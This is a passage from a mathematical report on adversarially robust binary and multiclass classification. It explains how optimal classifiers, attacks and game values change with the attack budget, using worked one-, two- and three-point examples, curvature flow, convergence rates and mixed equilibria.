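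A jump can also happen when the denominator is far from zero, because the equation follows one local minimum while a quite different decision region may come to have a lower worst-case error. Frank gives an example on the interval from −1 to 1, with ρ₀ = (1 + x)/6 and ρ₁ = (1 − x)/3. For small budgets the robust classifier flags everything to the left of (1 + ε)/3, so its boundary moves right by a third of any increase in the budget. Its worst-case error is 2(1 + ε)²/9. Flagging everything has a worst-case error of 1/3 whatever the budget, and becomes the better choice at ε = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22. The boundary, which has reached 0.41, then disappears, and about 23 per cent of unaltered inputs change label, although the denominator is ½ throughout.

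García Trillos and Murray prove that, in one dimension, neither kind of break can happen at very small budgets if the densities have continuous slopes, cross at finitely many points, and cross at an angle instead of just touching. For every budget up to some positive ε₀, the endpoint equations started from the Bayes boundary then give a classifier that is optimal among all decision regions. For mixtures of Gaussians, the conditions hold for almost every choice of means and variances.

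Their proof uses the matching argument from the first section. Near each boundary point, they pair malicious data with benign data at most 2ε away. The balance condition makes the two densities equal at b − ε and b + ε, which are exactly 2ε apart, and the crossing angle ensures that every other pair is closer. Because of these pairs, every classifier must make at least a certain number of mistakes, and the classifier from the equations makes no more than that. The construction fails once the matched zones of two neighbouring boundary points meet. When this happens, they expect the robust classifier to gain or lose a piece.

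### Curved boundaries and the perimeter

With several features the boundary is a curve or surface, and its curvature matters. Pushing a small patch of boundary outward by ε enlarges it if the flagged region bulges there, and pushing it inward shrinks it. García Trillos and Murray find that, for an attacker with a Euclidean budget, the balance condition becomes

ρ₁(x − εν) · ∏(1 − κᵢε) = ρ₀(x + εν) · ∏(1 + κᵢε).

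Here ν is the direction pointing straight out of the flagged region at the boundary point x, and the κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary, which are positive for a ball. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives the speed at which the boundary moves outward:

speed = −(∂ρ/∂ν + ρ · Σκᵢ) / (∂ρ₀/∂ν − ∂ρ₁/∂ν).

The first term in the numerator gives the downhill motion from the one-dimensional case. The second pulls in the boundary's bulges and fills its dents, as surface tension does to a droplet. Geometers call this second motion mean curvature flow.

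One of their examples isolates the effect of curvature. Data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and an input at distance s from the centre is benign with probability s. The Bayes classifier flags the inner disc of radius ½. Since ρ is constant there is no downhill direction, and in one dimension the boundary would initially stay where it was. Here the flagged disc shrinks. Among discs, the balance condition gives the radius

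r = (1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²)) / 4,

which at first falls as fast as the budget rises. In d dimensions the same calculation gives an initial speed of d − 1 times the budget. The square root reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.104, where the denominator vanishes and the speed becomes infinite. But the classifier never gets that far. At ε ≈ 0.089, when the radius is still 0.35, flagging nothing becomes cheaper than flagging the best disc.

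García Trillos and Murray prove that, in several dimensions, a smooth solution to the full equation is the best possible classifier for small enough ε, provided the two densities cross at an angle bounded away from zero along the whole Bayes boundary. They do not prove that a smooth solution exists, and sometimes even the starting boundary is not smooth. For example, if two malicious Gaussian clusters sit at opposite corners of a square and two benign ones at the other corners, the Bayes boundary is a pair of crossing lines.

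The pull on curved boundaries has a simple source. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, build on an identity due to Leon Bungert and colleagues that splits the worst-case error into two parts:

worst-case error = ordinary error + ε · (perimeter of the flagged region).

The "perimeter" here is the share of data that the attack newly turns into mistakes, divided by ε. Those data are the benign inputs just outside the region and the malicious inputs just inside it, all within ε of the boundary. As ε shrinks, the perimeter approaches the ordinary length (or area) of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data along it. Training against a weak attacker is therefore close to ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries through dense data. García Trillos and Murray show that the Bayes boundary initially moves at the same speed under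 both kinds of training.

The perimeter also breaks ties between classifiers that share the lowest ordinary error. As the attack budget shrinks, robust classifiers can approach only those with the shortest weighted boundary, according to an earlier theorem that Morris and Murray summarise. That theorem measures closeness by volume, so it allows a robust classifier to have a thin spike or a tiny separate region far from the Bayes region.

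### How far the robust boundary can stray

Ruling out spikes and stray islands requires the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other. Morris and Murray prove that, within any bounded window, the Hausdorff distance between the robust and Bayes regions goes to zero with ε. Their result also covers a milder attacker, who succeeds against an input only if a random perturbation would flip its label with more than some fixed probability. The rate they obtain is a multiple of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features.

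The exponent comes from a proof by contradiction in d rounds. The proof starts with a ball of radius R on which the benign density exceeds the malicious one by at least δ, and assumes that the robust region reaches into the ball's core. Each round moves to a smaller ball and shows that the robust region's overlap with it is smaller by another factor of ε. After d rounds the overlap is too small to contain a ball of radius ε, which is a contradiction. The argument works when ε is below a constant times R · δ^(d+1). Near the boundary δ is proportional to R, so ε must be below a constant times R^(d+2).

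With many features, this bound is almost uninformative. For example, with ε = 0.01 and ten features, ε^(1/12) is 0.68. Morris and Murray did not think this rate was the best possible and expected the true rate to be ε.

In October 2026 Morris, Murray and Kerrek Stinson largely confirmed this in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. Both bounds hold in any dimension and for an attacker limited by any norm. What counts as smooth depends on the norm. For example, a cube counts as smooth if the attacker has a separate limit on each feature. The dimension affects only the constant, which in the smooth case grows in proportion to d. This is consistent with the shrinking ball, whose speed is d − 1.

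The theorem requires non-degenerate data: inputs must occur everywhere with positive density, the densities must be continuous and must not vary too abruptly near the Bayes boundary, and the gap between ρ₀ and ρ₁ must grow at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. The last requirement controls the rate. By the threshold equation, a budget of ε moves the boundary to a place where the gap is roughly ε times the slope of ρ. That place is about ε away if the gap grows in proportion to distance, but about √ε away if the gap grows only as the square of the distance, even in one dimension.

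The proof bounds how far the robust region can extend beyond the Bayes region. Suppose it extends a distance D, to a point where benign data are more common than malicious data. Removing a ball around that point from the robust region prevents false alarms on benign data within some radius r, but it can add misses on malicious data within the slightly larger radius r + 2ε. The larger ball has about 1 + 2dε/r times the volume of the smaller one, so the removal reduces total error whenever the benign density exceeds the malicious density by a large enough multiple of dε/r. Non-degeneracy makes this excess at least proportional to D. Because the robust region is already optimal, no removal can reduce the error, and this limits D.

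The largest possible r depends on the shape of the boundary. Near a corner, the ball must fit between the far point and the Bayes region, so r is about D/2. The cut then helps if D exceeds a multiple of ε/D, or equivalently a multiple of √ε. Along a smooth boundary, the ball can have a fixed size and be placed so that it only grazes the robust region, so D cannot exceed a multiple of ε.

Morris, Murray and Stinson also give a heuristic reason why corners are worse. Suppose the Bayes region is a wedge with a right-angled tip. Rounding off the tip at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the error from attacks by about εr. It also mislabels a patch near the tip, which adds error that grows as r³. These effects balance when r is about √ε, so for a budget of 0.01 the best boundary rounds the tip at a scale of about 0.1.

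A robust classifier whose boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary makes only limited extra error when nobody attacks. The two densities are equal on the Bayes boundary, and near it they differ by at most a constant multiple of the distance to it. Moving a smooth boundary by a multiple of ε therefore adds only a multiple of ε² to the ordinary error within the window.

A defender has only a sample of data, not the densities. For a robust classifier fitted to n examples, Morris, Murray and Stinson prove the same two rates with high probability, provided that the data fill a bounded region in which both classes occur everywhere and that the sample is close enough to the population. The W∞ distance between them must be below a multiple of ε^1.5 for boundaries with corners, and below roughly ε² for smooth ones. The bound for smooth boundaries requires about ε^(−2d) examples, where d is the number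 of features. At ε = 0.1, that is around ten thousand examples with two features and 10²⁰ with ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. They expect that ε^(−d) examples would be enough, and attribute the excess to their method of proof. With ten features and the same ε, that would still be 10¹⁰ examples, so the guarantee suits problems with few features.

The theorem compares each robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, so it gives a kind of strategy stability around ε = 0. It does not compare the robust classifiers for two nearby positive budgets, and these classifiers can be far apart.

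### An island that grows and then vanishes

Suppose inputs lie on a line. Benign inputs have weighted density 0.5 between −0.7 and 0.7, and malicious inputs have weighted density 1.5 between −0.1 and 0.1, so the priors are 0.7 for benign and 0.3 for malicious. The Bayes classifier flags the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, where malicious inputs outnumber benign ones by three to one. Its error is 0.1, all from false alarms.

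Under attack, the classifier should enlarge the island and flag everything from −0.1 − ε to 0.1 + ε, so that it still catches malicious inputs pushed out past the original edges. The attacker can then push in benign inputs from a further ε on each side, so the false alarms come from an interval of length 0.2 + 4ε. The worst-case error is half of that, 0.1 + 2ε. A classifier that flags nothing misses every malicious input and has an error of 0.3. The two errors are equal at ε = 0.1.

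| Budget ε | Flagged island | Worst-case error (value) | Error without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| just below 0.1 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| just above 0.1 | none | 0.30 | 0.30 |

No other decision region does better. Protecting a length t of the malicious interval reduces the loss from misses by 1.5t and adds at least 0.5(t + 4ε) in loss from false alarms. The net gain is therefore at most t − 2ε. This bound is largest when t = 0.2, the full length of the interval, so there is no gain once ε exceeds 0.1.

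So the island widens steadily to 0.4, twice its original width, and then disappears. Just before it disappears, it contains half of all unaltered inputs, and all of them then change label. The share of unattacked malicious inputs that the classifier catches drops from 100 per cent to zero. The value rises at a rate of 2 until it reaches 0.3 and then stays level, with a kink but no jump. Misjudging the budget slightly therefore matters little to a defender who cares only about the worst-case error, since keeping the island at ε = 0.11 gives an error of 0.32 instead of 0.30. It matters a great deal to a defender who also cares which messages the filter stops when there is no attack.

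Islands of the sparser class behave differently. In another of Frank's examples, benign inputs have weighted density 0.2 between −0.25 and 0.25, and malicious inputs have weighted density 0.6 from there out to −1 and 1. The robust classifier moves both boundaries into the sparser class's region, so the unflagged island in the middle shrinks to a width of 0.5 − 2ε. At ε = 0.125 its width is 0.25, exactly 2ε, and the attacker can push every benign input out of it. From this budget on, the island protects no inputs, and the worst-case error is the same with or without it. The island can therefore disappear without any jump in the set of inputs that the classifier protects.

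### When two robust classifiers count as the same

That fading island complicates any definition of uniqueness. For budgets between 0.125 and 0.25, the classifier can leave any part of the middle stretch unflagged, however irregular, without doing worse under attack. Infinitely many regions are therefore optimal, although they hardly differ for the purposes of the game.

Frank's solution is the equivalence from the first section, which treats two robust classifiers as the same if every region between them is also optimal. If this holds for every pair of robust classifiers, the robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The ragged regions meet this condition, but the vanishing island does not at ε = 0.1, because an island between the two optimal choices, such as one from −0.15 to 0.15, has a worst-case error of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for each optimal choice.

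Classifiers with the same worst-case error can still differ in ordinary error, the error when there is no attack. In the fading example at ε = 0.125, flagging everything has an ordinary error of 0.10, and leaving the middle stretch unflagged lowers it to 0.05. A defender should leave the middle stretch unflagged, but can't learn this from the worst-case error, which is the same for both.

In one dimension, for data with densities, Frank proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to one whose boundary points are all more than 2ε apart. A flagged interval of length 2ε or less is useless because the attacker can push any malicious input out of it, so removing it adds no misses and may remove some false alarms. The same holds for unflagged gaps between flagged intervals. A larger budget thus leads to a simpler classifier. If, in addition, the data occupy a single interval and both classes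 occur throughout it, flagged and unflagged pieces may disappear or merge as ε grows, but the number of each cannot increase.

This makes the problem computable when there is only one feature. One solves the endpoint conditions, discards the solutions where the error is at a maximum, groups the remaining points into regions with gaps of more than 2ε, and compares their errors. No such method is known for more features. Frank points to a distribution, constructed by Bungert and colleagues, for which every robust classifier has a boundary too rough for the balance condition to apply everywhere.

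A robust boundary can be close to the Bayes boundary without being unique. Suppose inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and malicious inputs make up a quarter of those to the left of 0 and three quarters of those to the right. The Bayes threshold is 0. For any budget ε up to 1/3, Frank finds that every threshold from −ε to ε is robust, with a worst-case error of ¼ + ¾ε. Moving the threshold within this range changes misses and false alarms by equal and opposite amounts, because the densities are flat on each side of 0. The thresholds are not equivalent, so uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though all of them are within ε of the Bayes threshold. In Frank's other examples, uniqueness fails at a single budget, only at large budgets, or never. It never fails for two Gaussian classes with the same mean and different spreads, as long as the narrower class has the higher peak.

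### What ties do to training

Uniqueness up to degeneracy is also the condition under which Frank's result from the Gaussian section guarantees that training with a convex penalty finds a robust classifier. Such training gives each input a score, and the classifier flags inputs with positive scores.

The failure is easiest to see in the equal-prior Gaussian game at budgets of 1 or more, where the attacker can make the two classes coincide. Every input is then a tie, and scoring every input zero minimizes a convex penalty. Scores that alternate in sign on stripes narrower than ε also bring the penalty close to its minimum as they shrink toward zero. But the attacker can move any input onto a stripe with the wrong sign, so the worst-case error is 1, compared with 0.5 for flagging nothing. Without an attacker, the stripes would be harmless because either label is equally good for a tied input.

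Some non-convex penalties avoid the problem for every distribution, namely those that give a confident score in either direction a lower average penalty than a score of zero when the two classes are equally likely. This pushes scores away from zero and so discourages stripes. Convex penalties cannot have this property, but those that work in ordinary training are still safe when the game's value is zero, for instance when the two classes are more than 2ε apart.

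In the island example, the guarantee fails only at exactly ε = 0.1, but it applies only in the limit of perfect minimisation. At ε = 0.099, flagging the island has a loss of 0.298 and flagging nothing has a loss of 0.300. A training run that stops 0.002 short of the optimum could return either classifier, so in practice the choice is unreliable over a range of budgets around the jump. It is an open question whether well-behaved data in several dimensions have a unique robust classifier at small budgets.

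### Data with many small islands

The theorem with the rates √ε and ε assumes that the Bayes boundary has nothing rougher than corners. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for rougher data, where the boundary may break up into many small islands. They study how much the error under attack must exceed the ordinary Bayes error when a defender learns from n examples.

Two numbers describe the data. The smoothness β measures how gradually the probability that an input is malicious changes with the input. When β is at most 1, moving an input by h changes that probability by at most a constant multiple of h^β. The margin exponent α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are. The share of inputs whose probability of being malicious is within t of one half is at most a constant multiple of t^α. If the smoothness differs between features, the least smooth feature determines how much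 the attack harms the classifier.

Consider an island of width h on which the better label wins by a margin of about h^β. If the classifier erases the island, this adds about h^β · h = h^(β+1) to the ordinary error. If it keeps the island, the attacker can flip the inputs within ε of the edges, which adds about ε to the error under attack. Erasing therefore gives less error for islands narrower than about ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 this width is √ε, far more than the minimum of 2ε that holds for all data on a line. As ε grows, weakly separated islands disappear much earlier than strongly separated islands of the same width, which can survive until 2ε reaches that width.

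The total cost depends on how many islands of the critical width the data can contain, and the margin exponent limits that number. When αβ is below 1 there can be many, and in the worst case the attack adds an error of order

ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

Because the exponent is less than 1, the error can rise steeply at small budgets. With β = 1 and α = ½, the exponent is 0.75, and a budget of 0.01 can add an error of order 0.03. When αβ is above 1, the added error is of order ε, as it is for a single clean boundary. When αβ = 1, a logarithmic factor can appear. The value is therefore stable in every case, but for rough data a small budget may change it by much more than a proportional amount.

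More data cannot remove this term, because it remains even when the defender knows the distribution exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove, with matching upper and lower bounds, that the best achievable excess error is of the order of this term plus the usual error from learning from n examples. For two equally smooth features, again with β = 1 and α = ½, the learning error is of order n^(−0.375). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at about ten thousand examples, and more data beyond that reduce the excess error only slightly.

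The classifier that achieves these rates averages its data over wider neighbourhoods than is best for ordinary learning, with a width of at least about ε^(1/(β+1)) when all features are equally smooth. This averaging removes islands that are too narrow to defend, but it can also remove detail that would help on unattacked data. Zhang and colleagues identify ranges of budgets in which no classifier can reach the best rate both on unattacked data and under attack.

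## Jumps in the equilibrium when the attack has a hard limit

In the vanishing-island example, the robust classifier jumped while the value of the game stayed continuous. The value can also jump when the data lie at isolated points and the attacker has a hard limit, because a tiny increase in the budget can then bring a whole class within reach at once.

### Two classes at two points

Suppose every benign input is at −1 and every malicious input is at +1, with equal priors. When ε < 1, the attacker cannot make the classes meet, so a classifier that flags every input at or above 0 makes no mistakes and the value is 0. When ε = 1, the attacker can move every input to 0. The classifier then receives the same input every time and can do no better than guess, so the value jumps to ½. It stays at ½ for larger ε, because a classifier that flags everything is wrong on only half the data.

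The threshold at 0 is optimal up to and including ε = 1. Just above 1, the attacker can push both classes across the threshold, so the threshold's worst-case error is 1. A defender who slightly underestimates the attacker's budget can therefore misclassify every example when they expected no errors.

The Gaussian game had the same two means but no jump. Its benign and malicious inputs lie at many different distances from each other, so a growing budget brings them within reach gradually, whereas in the two-point game every such distance is exactly 2. With two classes, the value is continuous in ε whenever either class has a density, because an attacker with a slightly smaller budget can still match most inputs to points near their previous matches.

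For a sample of n inputs from two classes, the value is always a step function of ε. By the matching argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, it equals the largest number of benign–malicious pairs, with no input used twice and the two inputs in each pair within 2ε of each other, divided by n. As ε grows, each new pair that comes within 2ε raises that number by at most one, so a step is no higher than 1/n unless several pairs have exactly the same distance between their inputs.

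At a jump, it matters whether the attacker may move an input by exactly ε. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, compare a limit of "at most ε" with a limit of "less than ε". For two points, the value at the critical budget is ½ under "at most ε" and 0 under "less than ε", and the two versions agree at every other budget. For any data and any number of classes, they differ at no more than countably many budgets, because the value never falls as ε grows and so has at most countably many jumps. This report uses the "at most ε" version, which is the one that corresponds to a W∞ limit, as Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) note in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*.

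### Three classes at three points

Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally common classes in the plane. Class 1 is at (0, 1), class 2 at (1, 0) and class 3 at (−1, 0). The distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates, so each class is 2 away from the other two and 1 away from the origin. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move all three classes to the origin, where any guess is right a third of the time, so the value is 2/3.

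Moving class 3 to (−1 − 1/n, 0) puts it 2 + 1/n from the other classes, which is out of the attacker's reach for every n. The attacker can still merge classes 1 and 2, and the classifier gets half of those inputs wrong, so the value is 1/3. As n grows, the data converge to the original data, but the value stays at 1/3.

A small change in the attack has the same effect. Suppose the data stay fixed and the attacker's budget shrinks to 1 − δ for class 3 alone. The attacker can then move classes 1 and 3 toward each other by a total of only 2 − δ, and the same holds for classes 2 and 3. If the budget shrinks for every class, the attacker can't make any two classes meet.

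| Change, however small | Classes the attacker can merge | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 |
| Class 3 moves away by 1/n | 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
| Budget for class 3 falls to 1 − δ | 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
| Budget for every class falls to 1 − δ | none | 0 |

The optimal attack also changes. The original game has only one, which sends everything to the origin. After class 3 moves there are infinitely many, because the attacker can merge classes 1 and 2 anywhere on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and what happens to class 3 makes no difference. Suppose the attacker always merges classes 1 and 2 at (½, ½) and leaves class 3 alone. This is optimal for every n, but in the original game it causes an error of only 1/3, half of what the attacker could achieve. So a sequence of optimal attacks can converge to an attack that is not optimal.

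The robust classifier that Kim and Kwon give for the original game guesses evenly among the three classes at the origin. Once class 3 has moved, every robust classifier gives class 3 zero probability there, so no sequence of them can converge to the even guess. Always answering "class 1" is also robust in the original game, because it too is wrong on exactly two-thirds of the data. Kim and Kwon are therefore mistaken in claiming that every robust classifier of that game must guess evenly at the origin.

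One rule is optimal in all four rows of the table: answer class 1 within distance 1 of (0, 1), otherwise class 2 within distance 1 of (1, 0), and otherwise class 3. A defender using it has nothing to change when the value jumps, which is the reverse of the vanishing island. The choice among robust classifiers still matters. A defender who keeps the even guess after class 3 moves has a worst-case error of 4/9, compared with 1/3 for this rule. If the budget rises slightly above 1, the value stays at 2/3 but the rule's error goes to 1, because the attacker can push class 1 out of its region too.

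### Why the value jumps up at the limit and never down

In each example, the game exactly at the edge has a higher value than some of its neighbours. Kim and Kwon show that the value can jump only in this direction. If a sequence of data distributions converges, the value for the limiting distribution is at least as high as any limit of the values along the sequence. This property is called upper semicontinuity.

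Classification can become harder in the limit but not easier, for two reasons. First, a limit of permitted attacks is itself permitted, because the attacker may use the whole budget ε. Second, classes that coincide all along the sequence still coincide in the limit, and classes that a classifier can tell apart until then may come to coincide there, as points at −1/n and 1/n do. The same reasoning applies to budgets that shrink towards ε, so the value at ε equals the limit of the values at slightly larger budgets.

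This gives a defender only limited reassurance. Games close enough to the assumed one cannot have a much higher value, but how close they must be depends on the game. In the two-point game, the value is 0 at an assumed budget of 0.999, and increasing the budget by 0.001 raises the value to ½.

### Charging the attacker for distance

Replacing the hard limit with the smooth cost from the first section, as Kim and Kwon do, remedies the jumps. The attacker's cost for moving an input a distance d is (d/ε)^p, with p above 1, and the game's payoff is the error rate minus the average cost.

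In the two-point game the cheapest way to merge the classes is to move both to 0. Every input then travels a distance of 1, so the average cost is ε^(−p). Merging raises the error from 0 to ½. Merging only part of the data scales the gain and the cost equally, so the attacker merges everything or nothing, and

value = max(0, ½ − ε^(−p)).

For p = 2 this is 0.056 at ε = 1.5 and 0.25 at ε = 2.

| ε | Hard limit | Cost with p = 2 | Cost with p = 10 |
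|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.499 |

A ramp starting at ε = 2^(1/p) replaces the jump. It gets steeper as p grows, with a maximum slope of 0.71 for p = 2 and 4.7 for p = 10. As p tends to infinity, the values approach those for the hard limit, except at ε = 1, where the loss from merging always exceeds the gain.

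This remedy models a different attacker. Since one input can add at most 1 to the attacker's payoff, the new attacker never moves an input farther than ε, and it incurs a penalty even for shorter moves. It is therefore weaker against every classifier than the hard-limited attacker with the same ε. If the real attacker has a hard limit of 1.5, a defender who relies on the p = 2 model expects a loss of 0.056 but may face an error of ½.

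The value is also now the error rate minus the attacker's cost. At ε = 2 with p = 2, the attacker merges the classes at a cost of ¼ and the classifier errs half the time, so the value is ½ − ¼ = ¼. The smooth cost makes the value continuous, but in this game the attack still jumps as ε passes √2, where merging becomes worthwhile for the attacker, and the error rate at equilibrium jumps from 0 to ½.

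In *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2023) describe the two models as an explicit penalty and an explicit constraint. Their penalty is a coefficient times the squared distance, and they interpret the coefficient as the reciprocal of a budget. With p = 2, that coefficient is 1/ε². A constraint suits an attacker bound by a fixed rule, such as a maximum change per pixel, and a penalty suits one whose effort grows with the size of the change.

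### A classifier without a cliff edge

A smooth cost also changes the best classifier. For p = 2 and ε = 2, one robust classifier flags an input at x with probability (1 + x)/2 for x between −1 and 1. An attacker who moves a benign input by u gets it flagged with probability u/2, at a cost of u²/4. The attacker's net gain is largest at u = 1, where it equals ¼, and the same holds for malicious inputs. With a sharp threshold at 0, the attacker could gain ¾, because a move of about 1 would guarantee a mistake at the same cost of ¼.

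Carlier and Sylvestre (2025), in *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers that give each input a score and losses that grade the score, such as the logistic loss. They write that one cannot hope for a continuous optimal score under a hard limit. If the attack cost is continuous, a continuous optimal score exists for any two classes in a closed and bounded space, even classes concentrated at points. The losses must be convex, must never rise as the score moves towards the correct side, and must grow without bound for ever more confident mistakes. If the slope of the cost is bounded, the logistic loss also gives an optimal score with bounded slope.

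In their 2025 work on general loss functions, García Trillos and García Trillos quantify this for cross-entropy, the usual multiclass version of the logistic loss. When the attacker's penalty is the distance divided by τ, there is a robust classifier whose class probabilities change by at most 1/τ per unit of distance.

### What holds when the data change slightly

Kim and Kwon return to counting mistakes and prove three theorems about smooth costs. They let the classifier use any rule, including a randomised one. The cost must depend only on the displacement, be continuous and symmetric, and be zero when there is no movement. It must also be strictly convex, grow faster than linearly with distance, and satisfy a technical condition on its shape. The cost (d/ε)^p meets these conditions when d is Euclidean distance.

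The convergence theorem is the counterpart of Berge's theorem from the first section. As the data approach a limit, robust classifiers and optimal attacks converge along a subsequence to optimal ones for that limit. The proof gives each input of each class a score, which is the chance of a correct label after a move plus the cost of the move, minimized over all moves the attacker could make. The value of the game is one minus the average score. An attacker never makes a move that costs more than 1, so only the cost of fairly short moves matters, and the slope of that cost is bounded. With the cost (d/ε)^p, the score can therefore change by at most p/ε per unit of distance. A sequence of functions with common bounds on their values and slopes always has a convergent subsequence. Under a hard limit, the score can drop abruptly, so this step fails.

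The slope also implies that the value changes by at most (p/ε)w if the data move within their classes by an average distance of w. This bound gets weaker as p grows and the cost approaches a hard limit.

The uniqueness theorem adds the assumption that every class has a density and occupies a connected region. The optimal attack is then unique for any number of classes. With two classes, the scores are unique too, unless the attacker merges the classes completely, which requires equal priors. In that case, one can raise all the scores of one class by a constant and lower those of the other by the same amount. Outside that case, Kim and Kwon's conclusion that the robust classifier is unique holds wherever the attacked data land, but the classifier can still vary elsewhere.

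The theorem does not cover the two-point game, because the game's classes are concentrated at points, but the game illustrates the exceptional case. For p = 2 and ε = 2, flagging with probability b + x/2, cut off at 0 and 1, is robust for every b from ¼ to ¾. The theorem would not cover the three-point game with the summed-coordinate distance even if the classes had densities. That distance is constant along the flat sides of a diamond, so its powers are not strictly convex.

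The excess-risk theorem is the W1 bound from the first section, with a constant of twice the larger of 2 and the greatest slope of the scores. Here W1 counts a change of label as a distance of 1. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk of a classifier fitted to n examples is at most of order n^(−1/2) with one feature and n^(−1/d) with d ≥ 3 features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many examples.

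The theorem guarantees convergence only along a subsequence, so different subsequences may approach different robust classifiers unless the limiting solution is unique. It also gives no rate, so a defender cannot use it to work out how much data is enough. Robust classifiers that perform equally well under attack can perform differently when nobody attacks, as Frank found for hard limits. In the two-point game without an attack, the classifier with b = ½ makes no mistakes, while the one with b = ¾ flags a quarter of the benign inputs.

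### From changes in the data to changes in the attack

These theorems perturb the data and hold the attacker's cost fixed, but a defender who has misjudged the attacker needs a result that perturbs the cost and holds the data fixed. The convergence theorem still applies to one such change, a small change in the budget ε when all classes share it. The cost depends only on the ratio d/ε, so doubling ε has the same effect as halving every coordinate of the data, and a small change in ε is equivalent to a small change in the data.

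Other changes, such as a new exponent or a different budget for one class, need a separate argument. Suppose the old and new costs differ by at most η on every move that costs at most 1 under either of them. No attacker makes a move that costs more than 1, so against any fixed classifier the attacker's best payoff changes by at most η. As with the total variation bound, the value changes by at most η and the old robust classifier stays within 2η of the new optimum. This argument fails for a hard limit, because cutting the budget from 1 to 0.999 raises the cost of a move of length 1 from zero to infinity.

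In the three-point game with p = 2 and ε = 2, merging all three classes at the origin incurs a penalty of ¼, so the value is 2/3 − 1/4 = 0.417. Moving class 3 away by 0.1 lowers the value to 0.399. Reducing ε to 1.9 instead lowers the value to 0.408 if done for class 3 alone and to 0.390 if done for every class. For the last change, η is 0.108, so the bound holds but is loose. Under the hard limit, the corresponding changes removed half or all of the value.

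García Trillos and colleagues perturb the attack itself. They approximate the hard limit with continuous costs that increase towards it from below, and prove that the resulting values converge to the hard-limit value. For a budget of ε, their cost is zero up to distance ε, then rises by n per unit of distance until it reaches a maximum of n. The attacker is stronger under this cost than under the hard limit, so the value is an upper bound on the hard-limit value, whereas the cost (d/ε)^p gives a lower bound.

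In the two-point game with ε below 1, the upper bound is max(0, ½ − n(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.9, the bound is 0.4 for n = 1 and reaches the true value of 0 at n = 5. Convergence is slow close to the jump, where the bound first reaches 0 at n = 50 for ε = 0.99 and at n = 500 for ε = 0.999.

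## Games in which the classifier or the attacker must randomise

Most of the equilibria so far have paired one fixed decision region with one fixed attack. In some games no such pair is an equilibrium, because at least one player can always do better by switching, so the players have to randomise. A mixed equilibrium keeps both players indifferent between several options, so a tiny change by one player can shift the other's best reply entirely to one option.

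### A class that the attacker can push either way

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example on a line. Half the inputs are benign and lie at 0. The other half are malicious, split equally between −1 and 1. The attack budget is 1. The classifier chooses between a left rule, which flags everything below −½, and a right rule, which flags everything above ½.

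Each rule misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. The attacker moves the malicious inputs to 0, where neither rule flags anything, and moves the benign inputs to whichever side the classifier flags.

The classifier can exploit any fixed attack. If the attacker always pushes the benign inputs to the right, the classifier can use the left rule and cut its error from 1 to ½. The attacker will then push to the left instead, and the classifier will switch again. Randomising stops this cycle. If the classifier picks its rule by a coin toss, the attacker has to choose a side without knowing the rule, and the push succeeds half the time. The malicious half of the data still gets through, so the error is ½ + ¼ = ¾. If the attacker also tosses a coin for each benign input, both rules have an error of ¾ and the classifier cannot gain by favouring either.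 Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

Meunier and colleagues prove that against any given classifier, random or not, some attack that sends each input to a single place does as much harm as any random attack. The attacker randomises only to keep the classifier from finding a better reply.

Now let the attacker's mix drift, so that benign inputs go right with probability ½ + η and left with probability ½ − η.

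| Classifier | Error |
|---|---|
| Left rule | ¾ − η/2 |
| Coin toss | ¾ |
| Right rule | ¾ + η/2 |

The only best reply is always to use the left rule if η is positive, however small, and always to use the right rule if η is negative. The best reply therefore jumps from one rule to the other as η passes zero, but following it lowers the error by only η/2. The induced benign distribution has moved by a total variation distance of η, so this is the largest fall in error that the total variation bound allows.

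With η = 0.01, a defender who switches to the left rule lowers the error from 0.75 to 0.745. An attacker who notices can push every benign input to the left and raise the error to 1. A defender who keeps tossing the coin has an error of 0.75 whatever mix the attacker uses.

### Why a richer choice of classifiers removes the need to mix

The value of ¾ depends on restricting the classifier to two rules. If the classifier may also flag nothing, its error is ½ against every attack, and it does not need to randomise. No other classifier can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker can move all the data to 0.

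In every two-class game with a hard budget and a free choice of decision region, some fixed classifier does at least as well as any given random one. Let f(x) be the probability that the random classifier flags an input at x. For each level t between 0 and 1, the region where f exceeds t is a fixed classifier. Against the random classifier, the attacker moves each benign input to the reachable point where f is highest. That highest value is the share of levels t at which the attacker could get the input flagged. Misses work the same way. The random classifier's worst-case error is therefore the average of the worst-case errors of these fixed regions, so at least one of them does as well as the random classifier.

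In the example, the coin toss flags inputs beyond ½ on either side with probability ½. For levels below ½, the matching region flags both sides and has a worst-case error of 1. For higher levels, it flags nothing and has an error of ½, so the average error is ¾.

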